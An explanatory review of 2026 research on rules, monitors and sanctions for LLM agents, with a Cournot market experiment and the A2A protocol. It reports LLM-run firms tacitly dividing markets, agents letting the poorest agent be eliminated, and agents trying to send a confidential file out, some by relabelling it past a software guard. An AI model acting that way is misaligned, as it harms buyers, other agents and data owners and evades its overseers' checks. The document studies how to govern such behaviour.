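Formal institutions have changed how LLM agents behave in simulations, sometimes a great deal. None of the papers on these simulations reports using an institution in a real market or company. Companies do use A2A, a protocol that lets agents from different developers hand work to each other, but it includes no norms or obligations.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) came closest to reviving electronic institutions. It tested whether public rules and fines could stop two LLM-run firms from dividing a market between them.

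### Two firms in a Cournot market

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and prices then depend on total output. Here two firms can each make two products, and a language model sets each firm's quantities every round. The price of product j is

P_j = α_j − Q_j/β_j

where Q_j is the firms' combined output, α_j is the price when output is close to zero, and β_j sets how quickly the price falls as output grows.

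The design comes from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, who used α = 100 and β = 2. In one of their settings, each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and each had a different cheap product. With these numbers, the formula gives the following results per round:

| What the firms do | Each firm's output (cheap product, other product) | Price of both products | Each firm's profit |
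|---|---|---|---|
| Compete independently | 47, 27 | $63 | $1,444 |
| Divide the market | 60, 0 | $70 | $1,800 |
| Share both products but hold back output | 30, 30 | $70 | $1,500 |

The models cannot message each other, but they receive past quantities and prices and keep notes between rounds, so each can learn to stay out of the other's product as long as the other does the same. In all ten runs Lin and colleagues reported for this setting, the low-cost firm came to dominate its product.

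### The governance graph

Before each run, the software of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues publishes a manifest, a machine-readable file that contains all the institution's rules. Its core is the governance graph, a set of states that describe a firm's standing and the permitted moves between them:

Active → Warning → Fined → Suspended

A warning costs nothing. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and rise with repeated violations. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Firms can also return to the Active state, and a firm that behaves well for two rounds earns a credit it can use to reduce a fine.

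A round works as follows:

1. Each model reads a notice about its own firm's standing and its competitor's, then proposes quantities.
2. A program called the Oracle checks the market's history against fixed thresholds. It looks for firms that change output in step, firms whose output stays suspiciously similar, products dominated by one firm, and firms that specialise in one product.
3. If the evidence crosses a threshold, the Oracle opens a case, and the manifest's rules select a move in the graph.
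4. Another program, the Controller, checks that the graph allows the move, applies the sanction and records the evidence in a log.

Nobody can alter earlier entries in the log. Each entry also includes a digital fingerprint of the manifest, so an auditor can tell which version of the rules applied.

Fines should deter collusion if

pS ≥ π_C − π_N

where p is the probability that the institution detects and punishes it, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and π_C and π_N are a firm's profits with and without collusion. In the example, dividing the market gains each firm about $356 a round. A 35% fine on $1,800 costs $630, so it would cancel the gain if the institution imposed it at least 57% of the time.

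### Results of the market experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this institution with two alternatives. In one, the firms had no rules. In the other, each model's prompt banned collusion, market division and holding back output, but nobody enforced the ban.

They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 times under each condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition. The researchers measured how far one firm dominated each product and how far each firm specialised, compared with independent competition. They used these two measures to assign each run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

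| | No rules | Written ban | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The institution lowered the average tier for all six pairs. The written ban made little difference overall. For the GPT-5 Mini pair, the average tier rose from 2.93 without rules to 3.60 with the ban.

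The threat of fines was not enough by itself. The institution took action in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, but suspended firms only 12 times.

The experiment also doesn't show that the fines caused the improvement. The notices advised firms to "diversify across commodities", which directly lowers the specialisation score, and the written ban contained no such advice. A fourth condition with the notices but no fines would have separated the two effects.

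A bigger problem is that the tiers measure market division, not high prices. If the firms share both products equally but restrict output, as in the last row of the first table, buyers pay $70, the same as in a divided market. Yet the run would count as tier 0, because neither firm dominates or specialises. The Oracle's check for suspiciously similar output might catch this, but the outcome measure does not. Lower profits don't establish that prices fell either, since they partly reflect the fines. The institution clearly reduced market division, but it is unknown whether buyers would have paid less.

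### Rules that agents can read

Much of this design comes from electronic institutions, which the paper cites as a model. As with ISLANDER and AMELI, the rules are in a file outside the agents, and a general-purpose program runs them. But AMELI blocked any message that broke the protocol, whereas these firms can choose any quantity within their capacity and face the consequences later. The graph also describes a firm's standing, while an AMELI scene described the course of a conversation.

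The most important change is in the agents. Developers had to program each agent for an AMELI market, but a language model can read a notice that its firm is under review and change its plans without new code. This removes some of the work of joining an institution, although the firms in the experiment still had to submit their quantities in a fixed format.

Once agents read the rules, however, the wording can affect them in ways the designer did not intend. Chen (*Institutional Red-Teaming*, 2026) ran 33,924 games in which three agents had to contribute enough resources to reach a shared target. The games differed in what happened if the group fell short. Under one rule, the poorest agent was eliminated. If the agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10, the two richer agents can reach it together, or they can contribute nothing and let the poorest be eliminated.

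Changing only this rule moved the average share of eliminated agents by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.1 agents eliminated the poorest agent in 81% of one-shot games when the rule identified the poorest as the loser, but in 22% when the payoffs were identical and the rule hid who would lose. In repeated games, hiding the loser only delayed the problem, because the agents worked out the rule from earlier eliminations.

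The rule of removing the richest agent was the safest with Gemini 3 Pro but the least safe with four of the other six models. An operator that tunes an institution on one model may therefore have to retest it whenever participants switch to another, and in an open market the operator can't control when they switch.

Seeing a limit can influence what agents request, even when they need less than the limit. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* by Abdullah X (2026), four agents requested shares of a computer's capacity, and the software cut any request above 30 units down to 30. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were told to maximise the group's welfare, 2 of 256 requests were for exactly 30 when the limit was hidden, compared with 16 when the agents could see it. Adding a sentence that told them to request only what they needed reduced the number to zero.

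### When a written rule is enough

The failure of the written ban in the Cournot market does not mean that written rules never work. In Abdullah X's main experiment, a planning agent at one organisation had a confidential file and a task that needed a specialist. An outside specialist would do the job better, but the file could leave the organisation only with approval or after authorised removal of sensitive content. Each set of rules applied to 384 episodes:

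| Rules | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original restriction | 7 | 93.5% |
| Software guard that checks the file's current label | 22 | 93.2% |
| Software guard that checks the original restriction | 0 | 95.6% |

The detailed rule explained that summarising, translating or relabelling a file does not lift its restriction, and no agent given that rule tried to send the file out illegally. Agents did try in 51 episodes with the better guard, which stopped them every time. In 44 of those episodes, they went on to finish the task legally.

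All 22 failures of the other guard came from a loophole that Abdullah X had built into some scenarios. An agent could relabel the file, and the guard would then trust the new label. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of these failures.

A written rule probably worked better here because the agent gave up little by obeying it. An approved transfer earned 9 points and an illegal one earned 10. The Cournot firms were told to maximise profit, and obeying the ban meant giving up profit every round. A forbidden file transfer is also easier to recognise than a pattern of market division that two firms create over many rounds. But only one language model made decisions in the file experiment, so it tested rules for a single agent more than an institution for several.

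Han (2026) studied when adding rules helps a group more than using a stronger model (*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*). In one task, several agents each held some of the clues to a puzzle. Agents running a small Llama model and passing on checked clues in an organised way scored 58 percentage points higher than agents running a much larger Llama model without this structure.

More capable models made some of the structure unnecessary. In three tests, Han's rules for handling shared information gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 no extra benefit, while DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot. This probably applies less to markets, because a more capable model can organise evidence by itself but may still profit from collusion.

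Han also simulated agents that could gain by submitting false reports. Checking 10% of the reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. When a check could not reveal whether a report was false, sanctions had no effect at any of the four levels tested. These simulated agents were not language models. When Han put Llama and Mistral models in a similar position, the models reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so there were no false reports to deter.

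### Replacing the agents

In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) kept an institution the same and changed the agents inside it. Their simulated mining settlement has a central ledger that accepts or refuses every action. For example, an agent that claims to have delivered ore gets credit only if the ledger's record matches the claim.

The researchers fed some agents false information, shut others down in the middle of a task, and in some runs replaced the original rule-based agents with a language model. Performance changed a great deal. One false belief led agents to make about 900 useless attempts per run. But the ledger rejected every invalid action and gave a reason, and it never accepted the same work twice or a false claim of completion. Agents that restarted after a shutdown recovered their duties from the ledger.

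This shows a way to preserve an agent's obligations when it loses its memory, which matters for LLM agents that start each session afresh. The evidence on false claims is weaker than it looks, because all 2,581 of the language model's completion claims were true. Marsden and colleagues also did not test an agent that was trying to get around the ledger.

### Proposals without a test

In *Institutional AI*, the theoretical companion to the market study, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training cannot guarantee good behaviour once agents interact and have incentives to break rules. They propose governance graphs as a general solution but do not test them. Their evidence comes from studies of how models misbehave.

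*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) lists sixteen kinds of institution that a society of agents would need, based on the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Ruan then examined OpenClaw, software for agents that individuals run themselves, and the services around it. By Ruan's own scoring, these provided at most 19% of the necessary functions and no shared norms. The study identifies what is missing according to one theory, but doesn't show that adding it would make agents behave better.

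### Do agents from different companies meet?

Electronic institutions lacked open societies of agents to govern. The best evidence that such societies are now forming comes from the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google announced in April 2025. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that it runs in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, but gives no figures for traffic between companies.

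Agents from different vendors may also work for the same owner. ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP use A2A to connect workflows across their products. If a manufacturer uses software from two of these vendors, their agents may exchange tasks on its behalf. The agents need a common protocol but not necessarily an institution, because the manufacturer can set the rules for both.

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, the data platform Eon describes moving two of its own agents behind A2A. Eon also wanted customers to connect agents whose code it would never see, which is the problem the designers of open agent systems had in mind. But Eon found that A2A had no standard place for the identity of the person asking a question, so it put the identity in another field. This works because Eon controls both ends of the connection.

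Moltbook, a social network for agents, looks more like the open society that researchers expected. Ruan cites a study that counted more than 770,000 registered agents, about 12% of them active during the study period. When these agents tried to solve tasks together, they succeeded 6.7% of the time. Many agents whose owners don't know each other meet there, but this is little evidence of whether they trade or make commitments that someone would need to enforce.

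### What A2A carries

In A2A, each agent publishes an "agent card" that other agents can read. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes the card as listing the agent's name, provider, web addresses, skills and login requirements. Another agent can then send that agent a message, and the reply may open a task with a state such as "working", "input required", "completed" or "rejected".

Suppose a restaurant's agent uses A2A to buy a box of hake. It can find the fish market's agent, log in, place the order and follow its progress. But none of the fields and states Rijo describes would record that the restaurant must pay by Friday or what happens if the fish is spoiled. The "completed" state means that the task has ended, even if one party hasn't met its obligations.

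A2A also leaves permissions to the companies that use it. CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), a Chinese trade press article, explains that A2A and MCP define how an agent presents its credentials but not what it may access or which agents it may talk to. Companies could add obligations through A2A's extension mechanism, which Eon used to show where its answers came from. Both sides would then have to support the same extension and agree on what its terms mean.

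### Open markets or platforms?

Demand for formal institutions may grow because companies now have both agents and a common way to connect them. A buyer cannot inspect a seller's model, and a language model may find a profitable strategy that neither owner intended, as in the Cournot market. Advertising could be an early test, since Rijo describes companies building agents to buy and sell ad space. If such agents start making binding deals between companies, their owners will need records of commitments, ways to settle disputes and penalties for breaking agreements.

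However, a large platform can meet these needs by writing the rules into its own software, as online marketplaces did, without creating a formal institution that participants can inspect and other markets can reuse. Eon already does this on a small scale. It decides whether its assistant may choose a customer's agent automatically, and it checks the web address of every agent a customer connects. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built A2A into their cloud services, so they are well placed to add their own rules.

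The platforms look stronger for now because they have the customers and already control the points where agents connect, while the research institutions have only simulated participants. A public manifest would be more useful where no participant can dictate terms to the others, such as among competing firms that share a market or research centres that share equipment.
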